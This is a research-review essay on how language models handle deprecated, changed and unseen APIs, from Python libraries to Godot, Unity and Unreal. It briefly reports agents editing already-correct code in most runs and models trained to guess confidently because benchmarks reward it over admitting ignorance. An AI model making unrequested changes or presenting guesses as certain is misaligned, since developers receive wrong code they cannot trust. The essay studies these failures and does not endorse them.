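Galappaththi and colleagues collected 49 misuses of five data libraries and kept 38 after removing duplicates and those they couldn't reproduce. In 20 of the 38, whether the code was wrong depended on the data. The misuses were made by people, on Stack Overflow and GitHub, so the researchers could use them to test how well models spot such mistakes, but not how often models make them. They gave three models each misuse and its corrected version, 76 pieces of code, and counted a detection only if the model also explained the fault correctly,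 because models sometimes flagged faulty code for a problem that wasn't there.

The best result was an F-score of 61%, which combines the share of misuses the model found with the share of its alarms that were right. That model fixed about half the misuses. Its prompt included the relevant rule from the documentation and a description of the data. When the system had to look up this information itself, the F-score fell to 49% and the share of misuses fixed fell to 39%. These figures are rough because there were only 38 misuses, but a model that can't find a fault when asked to look for one probably won't reliably avoid it when writing code.

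*RustEvo^2* (2025) has more direct evidence on code that models write themselves. Ten models from early 2025 attempted the benchmark's 588 tasks, which are built around changes to the programming language Rust and its packages, with a description of the relevant API in the prompt. On average, they solved 65.8% of the tasks about newly stable functions on the first attempt, 58.2% where the function's signature (its parameters and the type of value it returns) had changed, and only 38.0% where its behaviour had changed but its signature hadn't.

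The score for deprecated functions was almost as low, at 40.4%, but it is less certain because each model was scored on only 24 tasks. Another model wrote the tasks, and they may not be equally difficult, which could explain some of the gap between categories. Even so, the gap is large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 78% on new functions but only 45% on changed behaviour. Old code that relies on the previous behaviour still compiles, so a developer gets no warning.

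### What an answer leaves out

In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) removed either a method name or the arguments of a call from real Python and Java code and had three models fill the gap. The models were the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot and two smaller open models, StarCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Two annotators then classified answers that differed from the human programmer's code.

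Copilot's Python arguments matched the human's in 65% of cases. When they differed, 29% of the answers omitted something required, 25% invented something, 12% added something unnecessary, 6% suited a different purpose and 28% were acceptable alternatives. Copilot therefore omitted a required argument in perhaps one case in ten overall. When its method names differed, 33% of the answers were invented, 25% were real methods unsuited to the job and only 8% omitted something.

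In one of their Java examples, a method that sets a private data folder needs both a suffix and the application's context, but the model supplied only the suffix. The Java compiler would reject this. A missing step is harder to notice, such as the `app_context()` wrapper that OpenStack's developers put around their Flask startup function. Zhuo and colleagues asked for one name or one list of arguments at a time, so their test couldn't detect a step missing elsewhere in the program.

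### How many mistakes are silent?

Miranda-Pena and colleagues recorded both how many programs ran and how many produced results that passed tests, which allows an estimate. They used three benchmarks of Python tasks that need libraries: DS-1000, with 1,000 data science problems; Odex, with problems covering 79 libraries; and BigCodeBench, with problems covering 139.

| Model and benchmark | Ran | Correct | Share of running programs that were wrong |
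|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DS-1000 | 76.8% | 47.7% | 38% |
| GPT-4, Odex | 57.0% | 35.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4, BigCodeBench | 79.6% | 46.0% | 42% |
| Claude 3, DS-1000 | 73.1% | 42.7% | 42% |
| Claude 3, Odex | 66.9% | 42.2% | 37% |
| Claude 3, BigCodeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 42% |

About two in five of the programs that ran were therefore wrong. This is probably an overestimate, since some of the tests were unfair. A common flaw was accepting only one of several valid ways to title a chart. The researchers identified between 3% and 8% of the questions in each benchmark as flawed, too few to explain most of these failures. These are old models, though, and newer ones would surely do better on the same tasks.

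The researchers also had another model, o3-mini, use the error messages to repair the programs that failed. The share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%, about a fifth as much. Developers who paste error messages back into a chat until the errors stop may likewise end up with code that runs but is still wrong.

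Counts based on error messages miss all of this. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers 86,726 errors in code from seven models, but it was designed to include only compilation failures and crashes. Tests can miss mistakes too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs by coding agents, about one in six. That study looked only at security repairs, where ordinary tests are least likely to detect a remaining vulnerability.

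Asking the same model again is a weak check, because it may repeat the same misreading. Mehta's tests of four agents give good evidence of this, since an agent's five attempts at a bug nearly always all succeeded or all failed. An agent's wrong patches for the same bug were also much more alike than patches for unrelated bugs, but that proves little, since patches for the same bug would be alike anyway.

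Mehta also gave the agents some code in which he had already fixed the bugs, along with the original bug reports. The agents should have changed nothing, but they edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

### Why "hallucination" is too broad a word

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that invented names are the least harmful mistakes in AI code because running the code exposes them. He treats ordinary bugs separately. He is mostly right about invented functions and classes. His argument is weaker for an invented parameter sent to a web service that ignores it, and it fails for an invented package name if an attacker has published a package under that name.

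Miranda-Pena and colleagues use "hallucination" for much more than invented names. They include passing the wrong type of data to a real function. They also describe `use_line_collection`, which a model passed to Matplotlib's `stem` chart function, as an imaginary feature, but it is a real parameter that Matplotlib has since removed. The model had been asked for a horizontal chart. When the researchers restricted it to parameters that exist, it wrote a valid call but didn't set the orientation, so the answer was still wrong.

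It can be impossible to tell from the code alone whether a call is invented or outdated. Zhuo and colleagues left outdated calls out of their categories because a snippet doesn't show which version of a library it was written for, so some of the "hallucinated" methods in their results may well be old ones. The deprecated imports that Majdoub and colleagues report are also hard to classify. Their example, `import openai`, still works, and the problem is the old-style calls that usually follow it.

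Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, deliberately avoided the word and used labels such as "non-existing function/attribute". They identified 87 types of problem from 914 candidate code changes with messages in which developers seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault, 299 ChatGPT conversations, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. Their method tends to miss silent errors, because a change entered the study only if its author had noticed the fault, and a conversation only if the model had apologised.

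These kinds of mistakes have different causes and need different checks. An outdated call was once correct, and a developer can usually resolve it by reading the changelog. An invented symbol is a guess, so the developer has to look for another way to do the job. Some wrong names belong to neither group. Zhuo and colleagues labelled a Java answer as a hallucination because it referred to a list called `navigation_main_menu_titles` when the project's own list was `navigation_main_titles`. A developer could find that error by searching the project's files, but not by reading any library's documentation.

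When a model misapplies a real function, checking that the function exists won't reveal the mistake. In another example from Zhuo and colleagues, a program had to find the point farthest from a given one, which requires the length of the vector from the given point to each of the others. The model used NumPy's `abs`, which replaces each number in a vector with its absolute value. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, but `abs` returns (3, 4). The function is current and accepts the data, so to find the mistake a developer has to read what it does or try it on a vector whose length they know.

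## Why do models get changing frameworks wrong, and does current documentation cure it?

The documentation for `abs` would have corrected the last mistake, and software can add such a page to a model's prompt automatically. Whether this works depends on why the model made the mistake. When a framework keeps changing, the right name may have appeared too rarely in the training data, the old name may have appeared too often, or the change may have come after training ended. Training has probably also rewarded the model for guessing.

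### Names that hardly appear in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays to explain the effect of rarity. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can reliably give the right date only if the date was in its training text. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

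They then prove a lower limit on how often a model will get such facts wrong after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Without some correction terms, which are small for a large and well-trained model, the limit is

$$\text{error rate} \gtrsim \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{total number of mentions of facts}}$$

Suppose the training text mentions a framework's parameters 1,000 times in total, and 200 of the parameters are mentioned only once. The model should then get at least about 20% of questions about the parameters wrong, if people ask about them in the same proportions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated that when many things in a sample appear only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all. The limit wouldn't apply to a model that always answered "I don't know", but that model would be useless at predicting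 text.

Some API names are easier to guess than birthdays because they follow a convention. The data library pandas has both `to_csv` and `to_json`, so a model that has seen one can make a good guess at the other. The limit is too pessimistic for these names. It fits names like Flask's `download_name` better, since the designers could just as easily have chosen `save_as`.

### Old code that stays online

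PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has twice renamed its function for least-squares problems. In August 2019 its developers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021 they deprecated that in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Old names often stay in code after such changes. Earlier research cited in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that developers eventually upgrade only 22% of outdated calls.

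Wang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 deprecated APIs and their replacements in eight libraries. For PyTorch, they collected 4,726 functions that used a deprecated API and 6,406 that used a replacement. For Transformers, a library for running language models, the old forms outnumbered the new ones 100 to 63. These counts suggest how much outdated code a model is likely to see, though the study didn't measure any model's training data.

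Seven models continued functions that had been cut off just before the call. The models were small or old: three versions of CodeGen, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, StarCoder2, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5. According to a summary by Ashik and colleagues, the models produced a deprecated call in 25% to 38% of cases.

The 25–38% range describes autocompletion inside a mixture of old and new code, so it's a poor guide to what happens when somebody asks a fresh question. In about a third of the 28,125 prompts, the human author had used the deprecated API, so the code before the gap was often old too, and a model that continued in the same style would be marked down. The models behaved very differently on these prompts than on those from up-to-date functions.

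### A cutoff after the release is no guarantee

A model has no training data on changes made after its cutoff, and it may also get earlier ones wrong. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested models on three versions of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Models with cutoffs after the release of version 2.0 in March 2025 generally did better on that version than models with cutoffs before November 2024. On version 1.3, released in November 2024, the models with the latest cutoffs still scored between 0.213 and 0.513. GPT-5.4, with a cutoff of August 2025, averaged 0.553 across the three versions.

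*LibEvoBench* found something similar in the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Models did worse on changed functions as releases got newer, while their scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. A release's closeness to a model's training cutoff did not explain the decline. A likelier reason is that little code exists for a new version at first, so the new form of a call is rare in the training data even if it came out before the cutoff.

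*NovelAPIBench* (2026) deliberately includes APIs that predate a model's cutoff but that the model still gets wrong. Keeping only APIs newer than each model's cutoff, or newer than the model itself where its maker hadn't documented a cutoff, shrank one test set from 348 tasks to 241.

### Why wrong answers sound as sure as right ones

After pretraining, developers train a model further to give useful answers, and they judge their progress by its scores on standard benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real bugs and a patch counts only if it passes the project's tests.

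Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and would guess right on one in five of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it averages 76 right and 24 wrong. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guesses, although the one that doesn't guess gives no wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering beats "I don't know" only when

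$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t$$

With a threshold of 90%, each mistake would lose nine points, and the model in the example would score much higher by not answering the 30 questions.

Like the tests, human ratings can reward a model for inventing a plausible answer rather than admitting that it doesn't know. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this is because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. The problem is worse in code, which has no normal way to show doubt. A call with `save_as="report.txt"` looks as certain as one with `download_name="report.txt"`.

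Models may still have some information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. In principle, an assistant could use its confidence to flag a doubtful parameter. But writing 60 lines of code, with dozens of names that could each be wrong, is very different from choosing among four options.

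There seems to be no published comparison of how sure models say they are on code questions and how often they are right. The nearest evidence is how often they decline to answer. In 2025, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later imply about 57%. The questions had changed by then, and most weren't about software, so this is only weak evidence that guessing has become less common.

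### Naming the version barely helps

In 2025, Misra and colleagues used GitChameleon 2.0 to test whether models avoid outdated calls when told which library version to use. Its problems cover 26 Python libraries and releases from 2014 to 2023. They chose versions that most of the models could have seen in training, so the difficulty was matching the code to the right one. One problem requires a violin plot in Seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o mini used the deprecated parameter `bw`, which that version replaces with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

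On GitChameleon, the models that scored highest from stored knowledge were o1 (51.2%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.0%), GPT-4o (49.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (48.8%) and GPT-4.1 (48.5%). Models did worst on new features and best on changes in behaviour. In RustEvo^2, by contrast, changes in behaviour were the hardest, though GitChameleon has few problems of that kind.

*LibEvoBench* has newer scores, from June 2026. Besides the older models mentioned earlier, it tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all without tools or time to reason. In each task, a model fills in a missing call in real code, names a function from its description, or recites a function's parameters. The table gives average scores for the best model in each family and for GPT-5.5.

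| Model | Unchanged APIs | Changing APIs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

These scores are much higher than GitChameleon's, but the tests aren't comparable because *LibEvoBench* mostly checks one name or one list of parameters at a time, while GitChameleon runs a whole solution.

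When the researchers added to the prompt a description of the missing function, without its name, scores rose by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version as well made no measurable difference to scores. The models changed some answers, but the new answers were no more accurate overall. Letting three of the models reason first raised their scores on PyTorch, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions still widened from release to release.

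When GPT-5.5 had to fill in a changing PyTorch function, only 0.4% of its answers came from the wrong version. Another 5.1% were real functions that didn't fit, and 3.7% were names from no version the researchers had recorded. Models tend to fall back on common functions that exist in nearly every release. Wrong-version errors were more common for parameters. When GPT-5.5 had to recite the parameters of functions whose signatures had changed, 4% to 6% of those it gave belonged to a different version, depending on the library.

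### When the prompt contradicts the training

The obvious fix is to put the new documentation in the prompt, but that text then conflicts with the patterns the model learned in training. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. For example, the training data may contain thousands of violin plots that use `bw`, while the prompt mentions `bw_method` perhaps twice.

Ashik and colleagues tested how often models follow supplied text over what they learned in training. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from releases after December 2023: 45 deprecations, 128 modifications and 97 additions. They asked 11 models to write a short program demonstrating each change. Every prompt described the change, usually in a sentence or two, and some also included the function's full documentation.

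The adoption rate is the share of programs that GPT-5 mini judged to make at least some use of the changed API, even incorrectly. The executable rate covers only those programs, so the last column of the table adds up the published counts for all 2,970 programs (270 changes for each of 11 models).

| What the prompt contained | Adopted the change | Ran, of those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, of all programs |
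|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a self-check | about 95% | about 74% | 67% |

The first two percentage columns average the three kinds of change with equal weight, and the last counts each program once. The documentation made the largest difference. The self-check asked the model to check its program for deprecated functions, missing or invented parameters and invalid Python, and to rewrite it if it found any. This helped much more than asking the model to reason before writing.

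Documentation sometimes made the models' results worse. GPT-4o mini, the best of the 11 models, wrote working programs for 94 of the 128 modified functions when it had only the description, and for 87 when it also had the documentation. CodeLlama 13B fell from 44 to 17. Modifications were the hardest kind of change overall, probably because the function keeps its name and one parameter changes, so the old pattern still nearly fits.

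Ashik and colleagues also classified the failures that remained after the self-check. In 195 programs the model hadn't adopted the change at all. It ignored the change in 82 of them, used only the old API in about 32, and mixed old and new in about 24. In one case GPT-4o mini had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, a function new in NumPy 2.0, but called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

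Another 781 programs adopted the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does caused 16%. Nearly half had nothing to do with the change, and many of those were syntax errors. GPT-5 mini classified the failures, and its labels matched the researchers' in 45 of 50 hand-checked cases, so the shares are approximate.

The models tested are a serious limitation of the study. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, the other was GPT-4o mini, and all had cutoffs before December 2023. Using older models was sensible because the test needed models that couldn't have seen the changes, but a current model should not be expected to fail a third of these tasks when given the documentation. Current models surely make far fewer syntax errors, for example. On the other hand, the study always supplied the right documentation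 page, which real systems have to find.

Wang and colleagues tried software that replaces a deprecated name as the model writes it, then lets the model continue with the arguments. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls from each open model. Adding a note about the replacement to the prompt worked much less well.

### Libraries that no model has seen

Companies often have private libraries that never appear in public code. Documentation might work better for these, because a model has no old pattern to unlearn. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two public libraries, both first released in June 2024 and so new enough to stand in for private ones. ndonnx is for building machine-learning models out of array operations, and numba-cuda is for running Python on graphics chips. The test had 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, each needing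 about five to seven different functions.

They gave the models the exact specifications of every function a task required, which is better than any real search could do. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model they tested, rose from 27% to 38% on the ndonnx tasks and from 30% to 39% on numba-cuda. The scores without documentation are above zero partly because some tasks can be solved without using the library.

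For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the documentation cut the average share of ndonnx calls to functions that don't exist from 26% to 2%. But their programs still used only 47% of the functions that the tasks required. In one example, the specification says that `multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array, and the prompt also described the function that makes one. The model still passed the raw input to `multiply`, and the program stopped with an error.

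In five of six pairings of model and library, Zhang and colleagues found that training alone helped a small model more than documentation alone. They had each model write thousands of practice problems about the library, kept those whose solutions ran and passed checks, and trained the model on them. The smallest DeepSeek model rose from 20% to 48% on ndonnx with this training, and to 38% with perfect documentation instead. This fits the idea that the models lacked examples, since documentation lists what each function accepts but may show few programs that combine several functions. Larger models may need fewer examples.

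### Finding the right page

In practice, software has to choose which pages to put in the prompt, and it often picks the wrong ones. In GitChameleon, Misra and colleagues searched a collection of only 536 documents, all of which were relevant to some problem in the test. When the search retrieved three documents per problem, it found about half of the relevant ones. Retrieval still raised the best models' scores to between 54% and 59%, with Claude Sonnet 4 highest at 59.4%.

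Web search was less effective. As an agent that could search but not run code, GPT-4o solved between 24% and 34% of the problems, compared with 49% when it answered directly. When it could also run code, it solved between 33% and 50%. The agent software may account for some of the drop, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same with and without search. Still, these results suggest that a search tool is not enough by itself.

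Retrieval did even worse on the private-library tasks. Three methods found between 4% and 23% of the functions needed, and on some tasks the retrieved text lowered the models' scores. Retrieval also interfered with ordinary programming. In one test, a model had to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper case, which takes a few lines of plain Python. The search supplied documentation for numba-cuda, and the model wrote a graphics-chip program, which failed.

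The documentation can also have gaps. *LibEvoBench* found that `torch.Size`, part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, was missing from the official documentation until July 2024.

Current documentation may also describe a newer version than the one a project uses. The same researchers collected about 70,000 lists of required packages from public projects and found that many projects specified versions well behind the latest. A developer on Flask 1.1 who copies the `download_name` argument from the current documentation will get an error, because Flask 1.1 only accepts `attachment_filename`.

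### Checking the code against the documentation

Majdoub and colleagues built a system that combines retrieval with repeated checks, and tested it on the 300 tasks mentioned in the last section, which use five fast-changing frameworks. The system works in a loop:

1. A model lists the libraries that the task needs.
2. Software searches the web for the official documentation and extracts import statements and short examples.
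3. The model writes the program and must use those imports.
4. Software compiles the program without running it and installs any missing packages.
5. A model compares the program with the documentation and the task, and sends back corrections until it finds no more faults or reaches a limit.

| Model | Library errors, model alone | Library errors, full system | Correct programs, alone | Correct programs, full system |
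|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 104 | 81% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 114 | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 122 | 67% | 82% |
| Mistral | 302 | 137 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 176 | 61% | 77% |

The system removed between 38.1% and 54.6% of the errors, but a program counted as correct if it compiled and used its libraries properly, whether or not it did its task. Excluding harmless unused imports, the reduction for GPT-5 is 33%.

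GPT-5's invented libraries fell from 28 to 11, but its wrong import paths fell only from 35 to 31. This is odd, since the documentation should give the correct path. The web search may have returned pages for the wrong version, but the published results don't show whether it did.

The researchers then removed one part at a time, using DeepSeek-V3. Removing the documentation raised errors from 114 to 177, close to the 196 the model made alone. Removing the initial list of libraries raised them to 164, removing the final comparison to 149, and removing compilation to 132. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the documentation, but the documentation was fully effective only with the other parts. The list of libraries mattered almost as much as the documentation, presumably because the search can only look for libraries on it.

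### Are search and larger models dissolving the problem?

Newer models are probably better at handling changing frameworks. In *LibEvoBench*, GPT-5.1 correctly named 55% of changing PyTorch functions from their descriptions, and GPT-5.4 named 86%. The share of the models' answers that matched no function in any recorded version fell from 34% to 5%. A model's generation seems to matter more than its size. Larger versions of Qwen3.5 scored higher throughout, but their scores fell as steeply towards recent releases as those of smaller versions.

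Tests by framework makers had similar results, with several agents passing every task for Next.js and Nuxt. The 270-change and private-library studies tested much weaker models, so their low scores are better evidence of which errors remain than of how many do.

The argument against relying on documentation is that a model may not look it up. *LibEvoBench* points out that an agent can write hundreds of calls in a single file and searches only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An old call that still runs causes no error, so nothing prompts a search. This seems right, so better search tools won't fix every case. The paper's results suggest, however, that the remaining problem is modest in ordinary code. When GPT-5.5 filled in calls to functions whose signatures had changed, only about 2% of the parameters it wrote belonged to another version. It did much worse when it had to recite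 every parameter in SciPy, scoring 80 for changed signatures and 99 for unchanged ones.

Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that if a test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing is still the better strategy whenever a search returns no clear answer. Their analysis also leaves out questions that depend on context the user hasn't stated, as questions about a framework usually do when the developer doesn't give the version.

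So current documentation probably does solve the problem for agents that work inside a project and can run code against the installed version of a popular framework. There is much less evidence about people asking a chat model. There seems to be no published test of how well the leading search-equipped models of December 2026 answer questions about changed APIs, and *LibEvoBench* leaves tests of complete agents with search to future work. A chat model usually can't see which version is installed, so its search could return accurate documentation for the wrong version.

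## What happens when the framework is a game engine?

A chat model answering a question about Flask often has to guess which version is installed. With a game engine, it usually has to guess much of the project too, because the developer builds a large part of a game in a visual editor rather than in code.

Unity, Unreal Engine and Godot are three of the most popular engines. *Assessing Frontier LLMs in Solving Game Development Problems* (Vasconcelos, Castro Filho and colleagues) describes Unity as the long-standing market leader, especially for mobile and independent games, Unreal as the standard for big-budget 3D games, and Godot as the leading open-source alternative. Developers write Unity scripts in C#. For Unreal they use C++ or Blueprint, a visual language of connected boxes, and for Godot they mostly use the engine's own language, GDScript.

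### A game is more than its scripts

In the editor, a developer places objects in a scene, sets their properties and connects scripts to them. The editor saves all this in the project's files, which are mostly readable text in Godot but include binary files in Unreal. A developer might paste a movement script into a chat window and ask why the player's character falls through the floor. The script may be fine, and the character may lack a collision shape, the invisible outline that an engine uses to detect contact. The developer would add one in the editor without changing the code. A model given only the script will probably suggest changing it.

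Game engine APIs are also large (Godot alone has about a thousand classes) and change often. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on Unreal Engine 5.7.4, and by the start of July Epic already had documentation for version 5.8 online.

Mistakes in a game also tend to show up late, because the engine calls much of the code only when a particular event occurs. A developer who checks only the first screen won't notice a fault in the code that handles a player's death.

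### Two names that Godot changed

Godot 4, which came out in March 2023, renamed many parts of the API. In Godot 3, `deg2rad(90)` converts 90 degrees to radians. Godot 4 calls this function `deg_to_rad`, so a developer can fix old calls by replacing the name.

The change to reading files is harder to repair. Godot 3 needs two lines to open a file:

```
var file = File.new()
file.open("user://save.dat", File.READ)
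```

In Godot 4, `FileAccess` replaces `File`, and one line does both jobs:

```
var file = FileAccess.open("user://save.dat", FileAccess.READ)
```

Replacing only the class name in the old code would give `FileAccess.new()`, which Godot 4 rejects. Checks for failure also have to change, because the old `open` returned an error code, while the new one returns the file, or null if it couldn't open it.

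A model that has learned from both Godot 3 and Godot 4 code can mix them. For example, a script that uses both `deg_to_rad` and `File.new()` will not run in any version of Godot, because Godot 4 introduced `deg_to_rad` and removed `File`.

People also mix up the versions. Chi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GameDevBench*, looked for Godot 4 tutorials to turn into test tasks. They collected 102 video tutorials, chosen by number of views, but could use only 57 because some came with broken code and others were labelled with the wrong Godot version. A model trained on these tutorials would have learned from the wrong labels too.

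### Thirty questions from Reddit

Vasconcelos and colleagues, at the University of Fortaleza in Brazil, came closest to measuring what a game developer gets from a chat model. In mid-2025 they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 questions from Reddit, ten each from the Unreal, Unity and Godot forums. People had posted the questions between January and June 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers pasted each question, with any pictures, into the ordinary web version of each model and kept the first answer. o3 did best, perhaps partly because by then it could search the web on its own in ChatGPT.

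The three models also did the grading. Each compared all the answers, with the names removed, to the most upvoted Reddit reply, and rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and usefulness as satisfactory, partially satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A rating counted if at least two of the three graders agreed on it. Each model had 90 possible ratings (30 questions with three criteria each), and the table gives the percentage that were satisfactory.

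| Ratings | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreal questions | 53.3 | 96.7 | 30.0 |
| Unity questions | 43.3 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Godot questions | 10.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Accuracy, all engines | 50.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Completeness, all engines | 16.7 | 80.0 | 33.3 |
| Usefulness, all engines | 40.0 | 90.0 | 53.3 |
| All ratings | 35.6 | 86.7 | 48.9 |

Completeness was the weakest criterion for all three models. On the Unreal questions, the graders found nine of GPT-4o's ten answers accurate but only one complete. Most of the ratings that fell short were "partially satisfactory", and no model had more than 8% of its ratings in the lowest grade. All three models gave an inaccurate answer to a Unity question about a distorted mesh (the surface of a 3D object). The two stronger models, o3 and Gemini, also gave inaccurate answers to a question about visual faults after a Unity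 upgrade.

GPT-4o's 10% on Godot comes from one answer, about making a collision shape from a mesh, which was rated satisfactory on all three criteria. None of its other nine Godot answers was rated satisfactory on any criterion. The researchers didn't investigate causes, so it's unclear whether the renames in Godot 4 were responsible. The questions for each engine were also of different kinds. Several of the Unreal questions asked for explanation or advice, for example on version control or on designing a system for saved games, while most of the Godot questions were about a specific fault, such as fast objects passing through walls. GPT-4o may just have been better at general advice, but that can't fully explain the difference, since Gemini did much better on the Godot questions than on the Unreal ones.

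All these figures are doubtful because models did the grading. The rule that two of three graders must agree is lenient, since three graders choosing among three ratings at random would meet it 78% of the time. The actual graders agreed on 261 of the 270 ratings (97%), which is better than chance but could partly reflect shared mistakes. If all three models had learned the same outdated call, none of them would mark it wrong. One of the three graders had also written the answer, so if it favoured its own work, it would have needed only one other vote.

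The graders compared each answer with a Reddit reply, and nobody ran the suggested code or checked the answers for invented names. An answer with a plausible but non-existent method could pass if nothing in the reply contradicted it, so the accuracy ratings are probably too high. The completeness ratings could be too low, since an answer that solved the problem differently from the reply would seem incomplete. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, because o3's lead is far larger than one biased grader would be likely to produce. All three models are well behind the current ones.

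### Ten thousand scripts and no working scene

*Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes* (Liu and Tatar, July 2026) tested whether four open models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, could build small Unity games. Each game had one of 26 goals, such as "Stealth" (cross an area without being detected) or "Capture". The models had one attempt per script, with no documentation or error feedback. None of the 10,400 scripts compiled into a runnable scene.

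The zero combines three kinds of failure. The published shares for each group of scripts imply that about 48% of the outputs contained no usable code and never reached the compiler, 32% failed to compile, and 20% compiled but failed because the test software couldn't find a starting point that would build the scene. In that last group, the model had typically written an ordinary component, such as a well-formed script named `Contact`, which a Unity developer would normally attach to an object in the editor. Some of these failures might therefore have been reasonable answers to a developer's question.

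The instructions also made a large difference. About half of the models' scripts compiled when they had only a description of the goal, compared with about 9% when they first had to write a structured plan and then turn it into code. The smaller models often responded to the plan with text that wasn't code, such as one token repeated over and over.

Liu and Tatar sorted the 90,673 compiler errors into two groups. "Grounding" errors involve types or methods that neither Unity nor the project has, and "hygiene" errors are structural faults such as a missing semicolon. Grounding errors make up only 16% of the total, but at least 47% without one model, Codestral. It produced 76% of all the errors, largely because its long answers drifted from C# into the style of documentation and the compiler rejected them line by line.

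The researchers interpret the grounding errors as missing knowledge of Unity, which seems only partly right. In their main example, the model planned a stealth game with its own scripts, including `GuardAI`. It then wrote code that attached `GuardAI` to the guards but never wrote `GuardAI` itself or the five other components in its plan. The compiler reported 31 errors, one for each reference to a missing component. Because the plan listed `GuardAI` among the game's scripts, it's at least as likely that the model left out a step, perhaps because Unity projects normally keep each such script in its own file, as that it treated guards as something Unity provides, which is the researchers' explanation.

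These results are weak evidence about leading models, because the four models tested were small enough for a studio to run on its own machines and had no chance to revise their answers. Even small models did much better in the same researchers' earlier experiment. In *Mage*, Liu and Tatar (2026) told the models exactly what form the script should take and gave them six rules for avoiding common Unity errors. With a plain description of the game, an average of 43% of the scripts ran, and 80% of the strongest model's did. The 7-billion-parameter model, which was also in the later study, reached 39%. Its limit on answer length was much higher in *Mage*, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

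Liu and Tatar conclude that the scripts that ran produced nearly empty games. These scripts scored about 0.12 out of 1, the same as an empty file would, on a measure that compares a game's path to victory with the original's. However, the measure depends on matching names, such as the same class responding to the same collision, and a model that never saw the original would rarely choose the same ones. A working game could therefore score badly. When the researchers supplied a description extracted from the original game, the score rose to between 0.82 and 1.00, but the description included the original code for each method, so a model could score well by copying.

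### Agents inside the engine

Coding agents can open the project's files and compile their work, so testing them gives a better idea of what strong models know about game engines. Four recent benchmarks each use one engine.

La and colleagues removed features from nine existing Unreal projects and asked agents to reimplement them in C++. The median human solution was 389 lines long. The agents had an hour per task and no web access, and a task counted as solved only if the code passed every hidden test. Chi and colleagues turned tutorials into 333 smaller Godot tasks, such as adding a walking animation, and also used tests to check the solutions.

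In *GameCraft-Bench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 140 complete small games in Godot and submit recordings of key presses and mouse movements with each one. Software replayed the recordings, and GPT-5.5 graded pictures of the result. In *UnityBench-Mini3D*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Unity China, wrote 77 Unity tasks with 1,178 tests and gave partial credit.

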